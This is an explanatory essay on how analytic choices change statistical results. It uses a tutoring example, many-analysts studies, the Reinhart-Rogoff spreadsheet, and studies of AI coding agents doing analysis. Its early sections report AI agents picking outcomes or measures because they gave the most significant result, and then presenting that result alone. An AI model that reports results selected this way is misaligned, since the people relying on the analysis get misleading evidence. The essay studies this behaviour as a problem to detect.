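# Analytic choices that cannot be checked when an AI analyses supplied data

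## The steps of a delegated data analysis and what a reader can check

In a delegated data analysis, one person supplies a dataset and a question, and an analyst chooses a statistical method, applies it and reports a conclusion. The analyst used to be a statistician or a consultant, but is now often an AI analyst, a language model that writes and runs code on the data. The person who asked then acts on the report, usually without redoing the work.

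An analyst must decide which records to keep, how to measure the thing of interest, which statistical model to fit, which result to put first and how to word it. An analysis path is the complete set of choices that leads from the raw data to one reported result. Most datasets allow many paths that a competent statistician would accept, and these can lead to different results. In many-analysts studies, where independent teams answer the same question with the same data, some teams have reported opposite effects. A reader of a single report sees only one path, and can check some parts of it much better than others.

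### An invented example with twelve pupils

A head teacher has twelve pupils who want tutoring but only six places, so she draws lots. In the summer she gives an AI analyst a file with each pupil's autumn and summer test scores and number of sessions attended, and asks whether the tutoring helped.

| Group | Autumn score → summer score |
|---|---|
| No place | 40→48, 50→48, 50→60, 60→71, 60→57, 70→76 |
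| Place | 35→47, 45→65, 45→55, 55→62, 55→75, 65→80 |

Her question, "Did the tutoring help?", could refer to the effect of getting a place or the effect of attending. Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity an analyst wants to estimate, stated separately from the method. The choice of estimand affects how to treat one pupil with a place (45 in autumn, 65 in summer) who came to only two of the twenty sessions. That pupil stays in the sample if the estimand is the effect of getting a place. An analyst estimating the effect of attending might leave the pupil out, but this would lose some of the fairness that the lottery provided.

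Then comes the measure. The analyst could compare summer scores, or compare each pupil's gain since autumn.

The next step is to fit a model, in this case a regression. A regression is a formula that predicts an outcome from one or more variables, and a regression coefficient is the difference in the predicted outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one of those variables. With summer score as the outcome and "has a place" as the only variable, the coefficient is the difference between the two group averages, which is 4 points (64 minus 60). A control variable is another variable that the analyst adds to the formula to compare pupils who are alike in that respect. By chance, the six pupils with places started 5 points lower in autumn (50 on average, against 55), and within the groups one extra point in autumn goes with one extra point in summer. Controlling for the autumn score therefore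 adds those 5 points to the coefficient, which rises from 4 to 9.

With so few pupils, another draw of lots could have produced a very different estimate. The standard error measures this chance variation and is roughly how far an estimate typically is from the true value. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate (slightly more in a sample this small), and the procedure used to build it captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

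A specification is one fully stated statistical model, including its sample, variables, controls and method of computing uncertainty. Here are four for the head teacher's file, all with the textbook standard error:

| Specification | Estimate (points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer score, twelve pupils, no control | 4.0 | 6.9 | −11.4 to 19.4 | 0.57 |
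| Summer score, twelve pupils, controlling for autumn score | 9.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 to 17.1 | 0.03 |
| Gain since autumn, twelve pupils, no control | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 to 16.3 | 0.02 |
| Summer score, eleven pupils, controlling for autumn score | 7.9 | 3.7 | −0.5 to 16.4 | 0.06 |

An analyst could defend any of the four. One report might read "tutoring raised scores by 9 points (p = 0.03)" and another "we found no clear evidence that tutoring raised scores", and each would correctly describe a calculation on the same file.

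### How an AI analyst works and what its log contains

A language model on its own only produces text. It draws a likely next word or word fragment, appends it to the existing text, and repeats. A surrounding program called a harness makes the model an agent by carrying out actions that the model writes in an agreed format. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or fit a regression. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model receives next, and the model uses that output to write its next command. A coding agent is an agent that can read and write files and run programs.

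*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a typical use of a coding agent. A researcher puts minimum-wage and employment data in a folder, starts the agent, states the question and outlines a design. The instructions may be as specific as an exact estimator or as vague as "find me something interesting". The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and chooses an estimate to report.

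Because the model draws its words at random, the same request on the same file can produce a different analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, survey data from 46 countries and asked it about immigration and public support for welfare. When they repeated the request twenty times, thirteen runs led with the same analysis as the original run. The model keeps no memory between runs unless the harness stores notes for it, so anyone with the same model, harness and instructions can restart it from the same point.

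The analysis log is the full record of an AI analyst's messages, commands and outputs before it reports, including the results it discarded. In the immigration task, the original run's log shows that the agent fitted the same regression to six survey questions about government responsibility, then picked the question about the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Someone who saw only the chosen regression would see one outcome and a p-value of 0.012.

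Logs also show that agents work in a different order from the one a finished report presents. Gunsilius and colleagues classified the steps of nearly 3,000 runs in which GPT-6-Luna analysed subsamples of a well-known dataset by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, on fast-food restaurants around the time of a minimum-wage increase in New Jersey. In 94% of the runs, the agent looked at the data within the first tenth of its steps. In 97.9%, it ran some analysis before writing any script to a file, and in about 23.5%, it changed its final analysis script after it started writing up. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", which invites exploration, so a neutral request might well produce less of it.

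Even a complete log lacks the GPT models' full internal reasoning, because the models return only summaries of it. Gunsilius and colleagues expect that most of the weighing of one analysis against another happens in that reasoning. A log still holds far more than a report, and some vendors have begun to give users part of one. Claude Science, a research application that Anthropic (2026) launched in June, produces what the company calls "auditable artifacts".

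### Computation, defensibility and selection

Suppose the head teacher is told that "tutoring raised scores by 9 points (p = 0.03)". She can ask whether the analyst computed the number as stated, whether the method is defensible, and whether the analyst chose this analysis because of its result.

A reader can check the computation by rerunning the code on the file. If it prints 9.0 and 0.03, the numbers in the report match the code's output. A rerun exposes a mistyped or invented figure, but it repeats any mistake in the code, so somebody has to read the code to find those.

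Judging whether an analysis is defensible, meaning that competent reviewers find no major methodological error in it, takes expertise. A reviewer of the tutoring analysis would ask whether the autumn test came before the lottery, whether the standard error suits the data, and whether the sample fits the estimand. Such a review is only a partial check, because reviewers disagree with one another and usually judge only the analysis in front of them. All four specifications in the table would probably pass, so the head teacher could receive a favourable review of the 9-point result without learning that an equally acceptable analysis gave 4.

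That leaves selection on results, which is choosing the analysis to report partly because of what it showed. If the true effect is zero, an analysis that the analyst fixed in advance will give a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This limit is guaranteed only for analyses fixed without regard to the data, so with selection on results the rate can exceed 5% even when every calculation is right.

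Gunsilius and colleagues work through a mild case in which an agent has two candidate analyses. It reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. If there is no true effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half of the time. But it almost always reports the first analysis when p is below 0.05, and datasets where both happen make up 4.875% of the total. When a reader sees the first analysis, the result is therefore falsely significant 9.75% of the time (4.875% divided by one half), almost twice the nominal 5%.

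This can happen without the analyst intending it. In another of their examples, an agent studying the minimum wage looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger response among teenagers, and reports only on teenagers. Even if the agent describes that analysis accurately and carries it out correctly, the p-value is unreliable because the agent used the same data to pick the group and to test it.

Expert review does not catch this selection, because an analysis chosen for its result can still be methodologically sound. In the restaurant runs, an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses sound, and the share rose to 99.5% after a second model audited the verdicts. Yet the agents chose each of the four main measures of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result on the data in hand as when it did not. Significance was not the only influence, since the agents chose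 one measure, full-time-equivalent staff without managers, 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. Human experts might have been stricter than these reviewers, which were language models, but stricter review of the methods would still not reveal why an agent preferred one sound analysis to another.

An analytic choice is unverifiable when a reader who has the report, the data and the code still cannot establish whether the analyst made the choice because of its result. This depends on the evidence the reader has, so more evidence can change it. If the head teacher had fixed the specification in writing before anyone opened the summer scores, the result could not have influenced the choice. With a complete log, she could see which analyses the agent ran and dropped, but not what it would have reported if the scores had come out differently, which is what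 selection depends on.

To find out whether the agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, somebody has to rerun it from the same starting point on altered versions of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues build a correction for p-values on this idea, which nobody could apply to a human analyst who remembers the first attempt. The method relies on an assumption they call "Trust your agent". The agent's code must really compute the p-value in question, and the agent must accurately state which analysis it ran and correctly judge whether two analyses are the same. The method also assumes that the instructions are fixed. If the person who asked saw an early result and reworded the request, that person did some of the selecting, and rerunning the agent will not detect it.

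### How many people delegate analysis to AI

Coding agents appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025. The most direct figures on their use in data analysis come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey by Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used generative AI in their research and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. This second share was 39% among economists and 25% among political scientists, but only 4 to 6% in education, communication and public health. Among coding-agent users, 97% had AI write code for analysing quantitative data, as did 77% of the other AI users. The invitation offered access to paid Claude accounts, which probably drew in enthusiasts and raised these figures. However, the survey counted only command-line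 tools and is now nine months old, so it may also miss some current use.

Policy researchers report similar habits. APPAM, a US association for public policy research, ran its *2026 AI Survey* (2026) in the spring. More than 80% of the 322 respondents used general-purpose AI assistants, and nearly two-thirds did so at least weekly. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers usage records from about 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

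Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists across fields for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and the average reported saving was just under seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI outputs and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, spread over everything the AI produced. The scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

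Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, measured behaviour directly, using over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, a check or a revision of the output after about one request in three. This figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat.

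## What human teams concluded from identical data

Most of the evidence on how much analytic choices can change a result comes from many-analysts studies with human teams. All the teams in such a study analyse the same sample, so sampling variation cannot explain why their answers differ. Researchers have since given some of the same questions to AI analysts, but the studies of human teams are much larger in scope.

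### Referees and red cards

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams had 61 analysts, 38 of whom held a PhD. The dataset covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and listed how many red cards each player had received from each referee he had met in his career. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

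The organisers converted the results to a common scale, the odds ratio. The odds of a red card are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, and the odds ratio here is the odds for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A value of 1 means no difference. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, or 31% higher odds for the darkest-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, nine found no significant relationship, and none found a significant negative one.

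Most teams roughly agreed on the size of the relationship, with the middle fifteen of the 29 estimates between 1.21 and 1.39. The full range overstates how far apart most teams were, because the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were extremely imprecise (the confidence interval for the second ran from 0.11 to 78.66). The next highest was 1.71. The teams disagreed more sharply about whether the relationship was significant. Two teams got the same odds ratio, 1.28, using different models and controls, but the result was significant for only one of them, whose interval ran from 1.04 to 1.57 rather than from 0.77 to 2.13. A third team got a significant result from an odds ratio of only 1.03, because its interval was very narrow.

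The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. After seeing one another's results, the teams argued about two controls, the player's league and his club. One team leader found that including them might have made some teams' results nonsignificant. The file gave each player's league and club at the time of data collection, but many of the red cards dated from earlier in his career, when he may have played elsewhere. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these controls to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to submit as final.

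Each team received comments on its methods from about five other teams before the second round of analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues expected the comments, if they had any effect, to make the analyses more alike. Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the teams' ratings of one another's work readily explained the differences that remained.

### Immigration and support for social policies

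In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where such differences come from by recording every decision they could identify. They had 161 researchers in 73 teams test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used immigration figures for 31 countries and an international survey with six questions about the government's role in areas such as pensions and health care. Each team first reproduced part of a published study, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running it.

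In the end, 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates. A little more than half were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 held that the data could not test it. (The paper prints 28.5% as the share in support, but 23 of 89 is 25.8%.)

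Breznau and colleagues then used 107 coded decisions and team characteristics to predict the estimates, and could not explain 95.2% of the variance. They describe the remainder as a "hidden universe of uncertainty", but much of it may come from choices that they did record. As a benchmark, they simulated 2,304 models that differed only in their combination of choices. In these models, 23 coded decisions still explained only about 16% of the variance in the results, probably because the effect of one choice depends on the others. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, cite a later simulation with the same data in which no single choice explained much, but combinations of choices explained much of the meaningful variation.

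A percentage of variance also doesn't show how large the differences were. Critics replied in print that most of the effects were tiny, and the estimates are consistent with this. They are in standardised units, so an estimate of 0.05 means that when immigration is one standard deviation higher, support is 0.05 standard deviations higher. The middle 80% of the estimates spanned only about 0.12 of these units, based on the percentiles that Borjas and Breznau report. In a regression with no other variables, an effect of 0.05 would account for 0.25% of the variance in support. Many of the "significantly positive" and "significantly negative" estimates were therefore close to zero and to each other. Results from most of the teams indicated that immigration does not make a large difference to support for social policies.

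The small effects do not fully explain the disagreement, because the teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's estimates that statistically supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Breznau and colleagues acknowledge that they let the teams decide what counted as support, and that "reject" generally covered both inconclusive results and results consistent with no effect.

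### Researchers' views on immigration

Before the teams began, the organisers asked each participant whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau used these answers to test whether researchers tended to find what suited their politics. The raw differences were small, with average estimates of 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. After they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills, experience and team size, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 and was statistically significant.

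They trace most of this gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into one measure
- whether to measure immigration as the share of foreign-born residents or as yearly net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year resemble one another
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

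The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and found that teams against immigration tended to use combinations with lower averages, which accounted for 68% of the gap. This calculation is partly circular because only teams against immigration used the combinations with the lowest averages, so those averages come entirely from those teams' own estimates. The data also contain no record of the analyses that teams tried and dropped, so Borjas and Breznau cannot say whether any teams searched, consciously or not, for a result that suited their views.

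The finding depends on a small number of teams, since only nine of the 71 were against immigration. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, the sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but attributed the result to a coding error. The adjustment for discipline gives each category of disciplinary background its own baseline. A team that is alone in its category contributes nothing to the comparison between political views, because the baseline absorbs its results. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively removed four teams with 80 estimates that went against the ideology hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer significant.

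In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism. They say they had already acknowledged the small sample and the use of secondary data, and they see no new evidence in the comment that would change their view.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models. According to a blog post that quotes their comment, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, three of these showed a significant positive association (the original preferred model and two close variants). Both pairs analysed the same 71 teams, but their results depended on which analytic choices they varied and which they kept. Given the small raw gap and the nine teams, the evidence that ideology affected the estimates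 is weak, but this does not rule out an influence.

### Analysts compared with sampling error

A standard error covers only sampling uncertainty. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, measured how much uncertainty the standard error leaves out. They gave 164 teams of finance researchers 17 years of trading records for futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large eurozone companies, and asked them to test six hypotheses. The first was that market efficiency had not changed over time. A market is efficient in this sense if its prices resemble a random walk, in which past movements do not help predict future ones. Each team chose its own measure of efficiency, decided how often to sample prices and how to define outliers, then estimated the average yearly change.

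The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. Menkveld and colleagues call this spread between analysts the nonstandard error. The median standard error was 2.5 points, and sampling error of that size alone would make the middle half span about 3.4 points. The choice of analyst therefore produced about twice as much spread as sampling error would, and the participants underestimated this spread. It was smaller for hypotheses that involved fewer decisions, such as whether a market share had changed.

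The finance results also give more reason than the football results to think that review helps. Reports that independent evaluators rated one standard deviation higher had a nonstandard error about a third smaller, and several stages of feedback together reduced the spread significantly. Teams with stronger credentials produced fewer extreme estimates, but their estimates in the middle of the distribution were no less spread out.

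Results also varied between teams in brain imaging, where a raw scan goes through many processing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a project with dozens of teams in 2020. Breznau and colleagues cite it, along with the finance study, as having found large differences between teams and explained little of the variation.

### One hundred published claims

Each of these projects used a single dataset, and the organisers may have picked questions that analysts were especially likely to disagree on. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study, gave it and the original data to at least five analysts, and asked each analyst for a single main result.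 This produced 504 reanalyses.

The reanalysts often got different effect sizes but rarely reached the opposite conclusion. Of the effect sizes that the organisers could compare, 34% were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% were within 0.20. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80.

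These figures conflict less with the earlier studies than they appear to. For every claim in the sample, the original paper had reported evidence of an effect in a particular direction, and the analysts knew that direction. When the data contain a clear effect, another analyst may find a weaker effect or none, but will rarely find the opposite one. The immigration teams were estimating an effect close to zero, so a modest shift in the estimate could change its sign.

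Estimates came within 0.05 of the original in 44% of reanalyses of experiments, but in only 28% of reanalyses of observational studies, in which researchers don't assign treatments. The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original reports. Aczel and colleagues cannot tell whether the original authors leaned towards large effects or the reanalysts towards small ones. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly came no closer to the original results.

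### Whether all the analyses deserve equal weight

A spread of results is alarming only if the analyses behind it are about equally good. The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argue that analyses often differ in quality, and that treating every alternative as equally reasonable can exaggerate the uncertainty. A result from a bad analysis reflects a mistake rather than the limits of the data.

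A likely example in the red-card study is the decision by six of the 29 teams to control for the number of goals a player had scored. A player who is sent off cannot score in the rest of the match and usually misses the next one, so his goals are partly a consequence of his red cards. Controlling for a consequence of the outcome can distort the estimate. The outdated league and club records are a harder case, because an analyst could argue that a rough control is better than none.

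If poor analyses caused most of the disagreement, the better ones should agree more closely. In the finance study, higher-rated reports did have a smaller spread. But in the football study, peer ratings did not explain the differences among teams. In the sample of published claims, analyses that reviewers rated medium quality matched the original conclusion more often than those rated high quality, although Aczel and colleagues say this could be noise.

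Ratings are an imperfect guide because the reviewers do not know the right answer either. In the immigration study, participants scored other teams' designs without seeing the results, and gave moderate teams the highest average score. Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers may have favoured conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the null result that every team had started from, and that an unconventional design might still describe the world better. Removing bad analyses is worthwhile, but the evidence so far does not show that it would eliminate most of the disagreement.

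### Whether the teams answered the same question

In 2021, Auspurg and Brüderl had made a different objection, to the red-card study. They argue that the teams disagreed largely because the organisers had not specified the estimand. "Are dark-skinned players more likely to receive red cards?" could be about the plain difference between two groups of players, in which case an analyst should add no controls. It could also be about discrimination. The analyst then has to compare players who are alike in other respects, such as position, because defenders may commit more fouls than forwards whatever their skin tone.

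Auspurg and Brüderl found both readings in the teams' reports. Other teams had looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and some had deliberately tried unusual methods to add variety. When Auspurg and Brüderl limited the question to discrimination and ran hundreds of specifications, their results varied much less than the 29 teams' had. They do not want to abandon many-analysts studies. *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science*, a notice from their Munich research group, Quantitative Social Research, presents their later recommendations as a way to promote such studies.

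The organisers of these studies can answer that vague questions are normal. Menkveld and colleagues count the step from a general question to a measurable one as an important source of the variation they set out to study, and Breznau and colleagues chose their hypothesis because it was typical of social research. They also point out that one research team builds all the simulated analyses from its own way of working, and may leave out choices that other teams would make. Even so, they agree that researchers should state their hypotheses more clearly. Like the organisers of the football study, someone who sends an analyst a loosely worded question cannot tell from one answer which version of the question the analyst had in mind.

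### One task with less and less freedom

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested the objection by having the same researchers repeat a task under tighter instructions. They estimated how the US programme Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) affected the probability that eligible people worked full-time. DACA gives some immigrants who arrived as children temporary protection from deportation and permission to work. The organisers recruited researchers with experience in applied microeconomics, and 146 teams completed all three rounds.

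In Task 1, the researchers knew the policy, the outcome and the source of the data, a large US census survey, and chose almost everything else. In Task 2, the organisers also specified who counted as affected and who belonged in the comparison group, and told the researchers to compare how employment changed in the two groups after the policy began. In Task 3, the researchers had the same instructions and a file the organisers had already cleaned.

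| | Task 1: free choice | Task 2: groups and design fixed | Task 3: cleaned data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Middle half of sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

The range covering the middle half of the estimates widened slightly in Task 2, from 3.7 to 4.3 points, and narrowed to 2.7 only in Task 3. If a vague question had been the main problem, the estimates should have moved closer together in Task 2. Huntington-Klein and Portner lead with weighted figures, which give more influence to precise estimates and follow the same pattern (3.1, 4.0 and 2.4 points).

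They attribute the increase in Task 2 mainly to researchers who did not fully follow the instructions. Following them exactly should have produced about the same sample as in Task 3, some 17,400 records, but at least three-quarters of the researchers had more. Written instructions on whom to include did not ensure that the code selected those people. The test of a fixed question was therefore imperfect, because some researchers were in effect still answering a different one.

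Cleaning the data changed the median estimate as well as the spread. The median rose from 3.2 points in Task 2 to 5.0 in Task 3, although the intended comparison was the same.

By Task 3, the disagreement in the middle of the distribution was about as large as sampling error. Under Menkveld and colleagues' conversion, a standard error of 1.8 points implies a middle half about 2.4 points wide, close to the observed 2.7. In Task 1, the observed spread was about four times what the typical standard error implied. Part of the fall in this ratio came from the smaller samples in Task 3, which made the standard errors larger, rather than from closer agreement.

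The narrowing is also less certain than the table suggests. Huntington-Klein and Portner consider it meaningful, but the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant, because a few extreme results remained in every round. Even with the same cleaned file and design, one researcher reported that the programme had reduced full-time work by 81 percentage points, and another reported an increase of 65. The organisers took the results from a survey of participants and did not check them against the code, so some of these figures could be reporting errors. Peer review between the rounds had no detectable effect on the estimates, and neither did the researchers' background or experience.

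## Choosing the records and the measures

In the DACA study, the median estimate rose once the researchers worked from a cleaned file, probably in large part because of how they had built their own analysis samples earlier. An analysis sample is the set of records and variables that goes into the model. An analyst builds it before fitting the model, often in a few lines of code, and the number of records left may be the only trace of that code in the report.

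### From a raw file to an analysis sample

In the head teacher's file, pupils with a tutoring place gained 9.0 points more on average than pupils without one. Each row of this table changes one thing about the file or which pupils stay in it.

| Change | Pupils | Difference in average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9.0 |
| The best tutored pupil misses the summer test and the school's system stores a 0 | 12 | −4.3 |
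| The analyst drops that pupil | 11 | 8.8 |
| One tutored pupil (45 in autumn, 65 in summer) appears twice | 13 | 9.9 |
| The analyst drops the two pupils whose scores fell | 10 | 5.3 |
| The analyst keeps only pupils who scored below 50 in autumn | 4 | 6.0 |
| The analyst keeps only pupils who scored 50 or below in autumn | 6 | 8.7 |

Many databases store a missing value as a number such as 0, −1 or 999, and statistical software treats it as a real measurement unless the analyst says otherwise. If a school database stores absent pupils' test scores this way, an average of −4.3 might make a head teacher suspicious. But in a file of twelve thousand pupils, a few false zeros would move the average by only a fraction of a point, and probably nobody would notice. Dropping the absent pupils is also a choice that can affect the average, because pupils who miss a test may differ from those who sit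 it.

Duplicate rows are easy to remove when they are identical, but harder when the same pupil appears as "Sam Lee" and "Lee, Sam". A missed duplicate gives one pupil double weight and makes the sample look bigger, so the standard error tends to come out too small and the result looks more precise than it is. The test tables in *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), a study of how well language models prepare data, include duplicates with typos, as well as missing values written as −1 or "Unknown".

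The outlier rule in the table removes the only two pupils whose scores fell between autumn and summer, and both were in the group without places. Removing them raises that group's average and cuts the estimate by about 40%. The rule sounds neutral because a pupil is unlikely to know less in summer than in autumn. A report could accurately state that the analyst "removed two implausible records", and few readers would ask which group they came from.

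The last two rows differ only in how the code treats a score of exactly 50, and the phrase "low-scoring pupils" fits both. Cut-off dates raise the same problem. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many patients return within 30 days, and its file ends on 31 December. An analyst who keeps the December discharges will count some patients as not returning only because the file ends before they come back. The resulting return rate is too low but still believable.

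Merging categories also changes results. If the head teacher wants to know how many pupils "reached 60" in the summer, the answer is four tutored pupils and three others. If the code counts only scores above 60, the numbers are four and two, and the gap doubles from one pupil to two. The choice of variable can matter even more. Using gains instead of summer scores raised the estimate from 4 to 9 points.

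The output doesn't show any of this, because the software prints the same layout of coefficients, standard errors and p-values for any sample and calculates them as if the sample were the right one. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which examines how well published results hold up when AI agents vary the analysis, lists the rule for cleaning the sample as one of two decisive choices in a finance study.

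### Debt and growth

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt and economic growth in 20 advanced economies. They sorted each country's years from 1946 to 2009 into four groups by debt relative to GDP. They reported average growth of at least 2.8% a year in each of the three lower-debt groups and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the average for the highest-debt group from Reinhart and Rogoff's own spreadsheet and got 2.2%.

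Most of the difference has three causes. A formula in the spreadsheet covered rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also excluded the first post-war years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and did not mention this in the paper. Finally, they averaged within each country before averaging across countries, so every country counted equally, however many high-debt years it had. Herndon and colleagues weighted every year equally instead, and calculated the average for each combination:

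| Included in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying mistake | −0.1% |

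Each cause lowers the average by 0.3 points on its own, but the excluded years and the country weights together lower it by 1.9 because of New Zealand. In the four excluded years, New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7% and 11.9%, shrank by 9.9%, then grew by 10.8%. Excluding them left it with one high-debt year, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. The spreadsheet error and the exclusions left seven countries in the group, so 1951 alone made up a seventh of the final average, as much as Britain's 19 years.

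Because the causes reinforce one another, there is no single correct way to divide the 2.3 points between them. One reasonable method is to add the three causes in each of the six possible orders and average what each contributes. By this method, the weighting accounts for about 1.0 point, the excluded years for 0.9 and the spreadsheet error for 0.3. The remaining 0.1 comes from the copying mistake, which turned New Zealand's −7.6% into −7.9%. The spreadsheet error was the smallest of the three main causes, although the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributed the −0.1% to "a basic Excel error".

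The formula error was also the easiest to settle, because anyone with the spreadsheet could see that the formula missed five rows. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the mistake. The spreadsheet also showed which years they had excluded, but not why. They remarked in their paper that years with both high growth and high debt were clustered after the Second World War. Yet they kept the American figures for 1946 to 1949, when the US economy shrank in three years out of four. Their choice to weight countries equally is a matter of judgement. Herndon and colleagues consider it inappropriate, but they concede that successive years in one country resemble each other, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand.

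Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always put more weight on medians than on averages. Their published median growth rate was 1.6% for the high-debt group and 2.9% for the group below it. When they corrected the error and restored the missing years but kept their weighting, the high-debt median rose to 2.5%. Growth is still lower in the high-debt group after the corrections. In the averages that Herndon and colleagues prefer, the gap between the two highest-debt groups is 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 points in the published averages.

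The results were in public use for more than three years before the critics had the working spreadsheet. Reinhart and Rogoff wrote about them in the *Financial Times* in January 2010, and Reinhart used them as the basis for testimony to a US House of Representatives committee in 2011. A 2013 budget plan that the House passed cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. Reinhart and Rogoff's website had the country data during this time, but not the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the results. According to the World Economic Forum, Robert Pollin at first assumed that the mistake was Herndon's. Reinhart and Rogoff sent the spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique was online eleven days later.

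### Reproducing published results without the code

Researchers can now put AI analysts in the position Herndon was in before April 2013, when he had the paper and the data but not the calculations. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan on immigration and support for social policy. The 73 human teams had started from the same paper. The agents were Claude Code, with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model, and Codex, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

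The agents worked at five levels of information:

- the research question and the data
- the same, plus a description of the methods
- the same, plus the published results
- the same, plus the original code
- everything, including the full paper and access to the web

A coefficient counted as an exact match if its odds ratio and test statistic were right to three decimal places and it had the right number of significance stars. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average. Codex matched 1.1% when it had only the methods and 39.4% when it also had the published results. With the code, both agents reproduced everything except one cell, where the paper had printed two stars instead of one.

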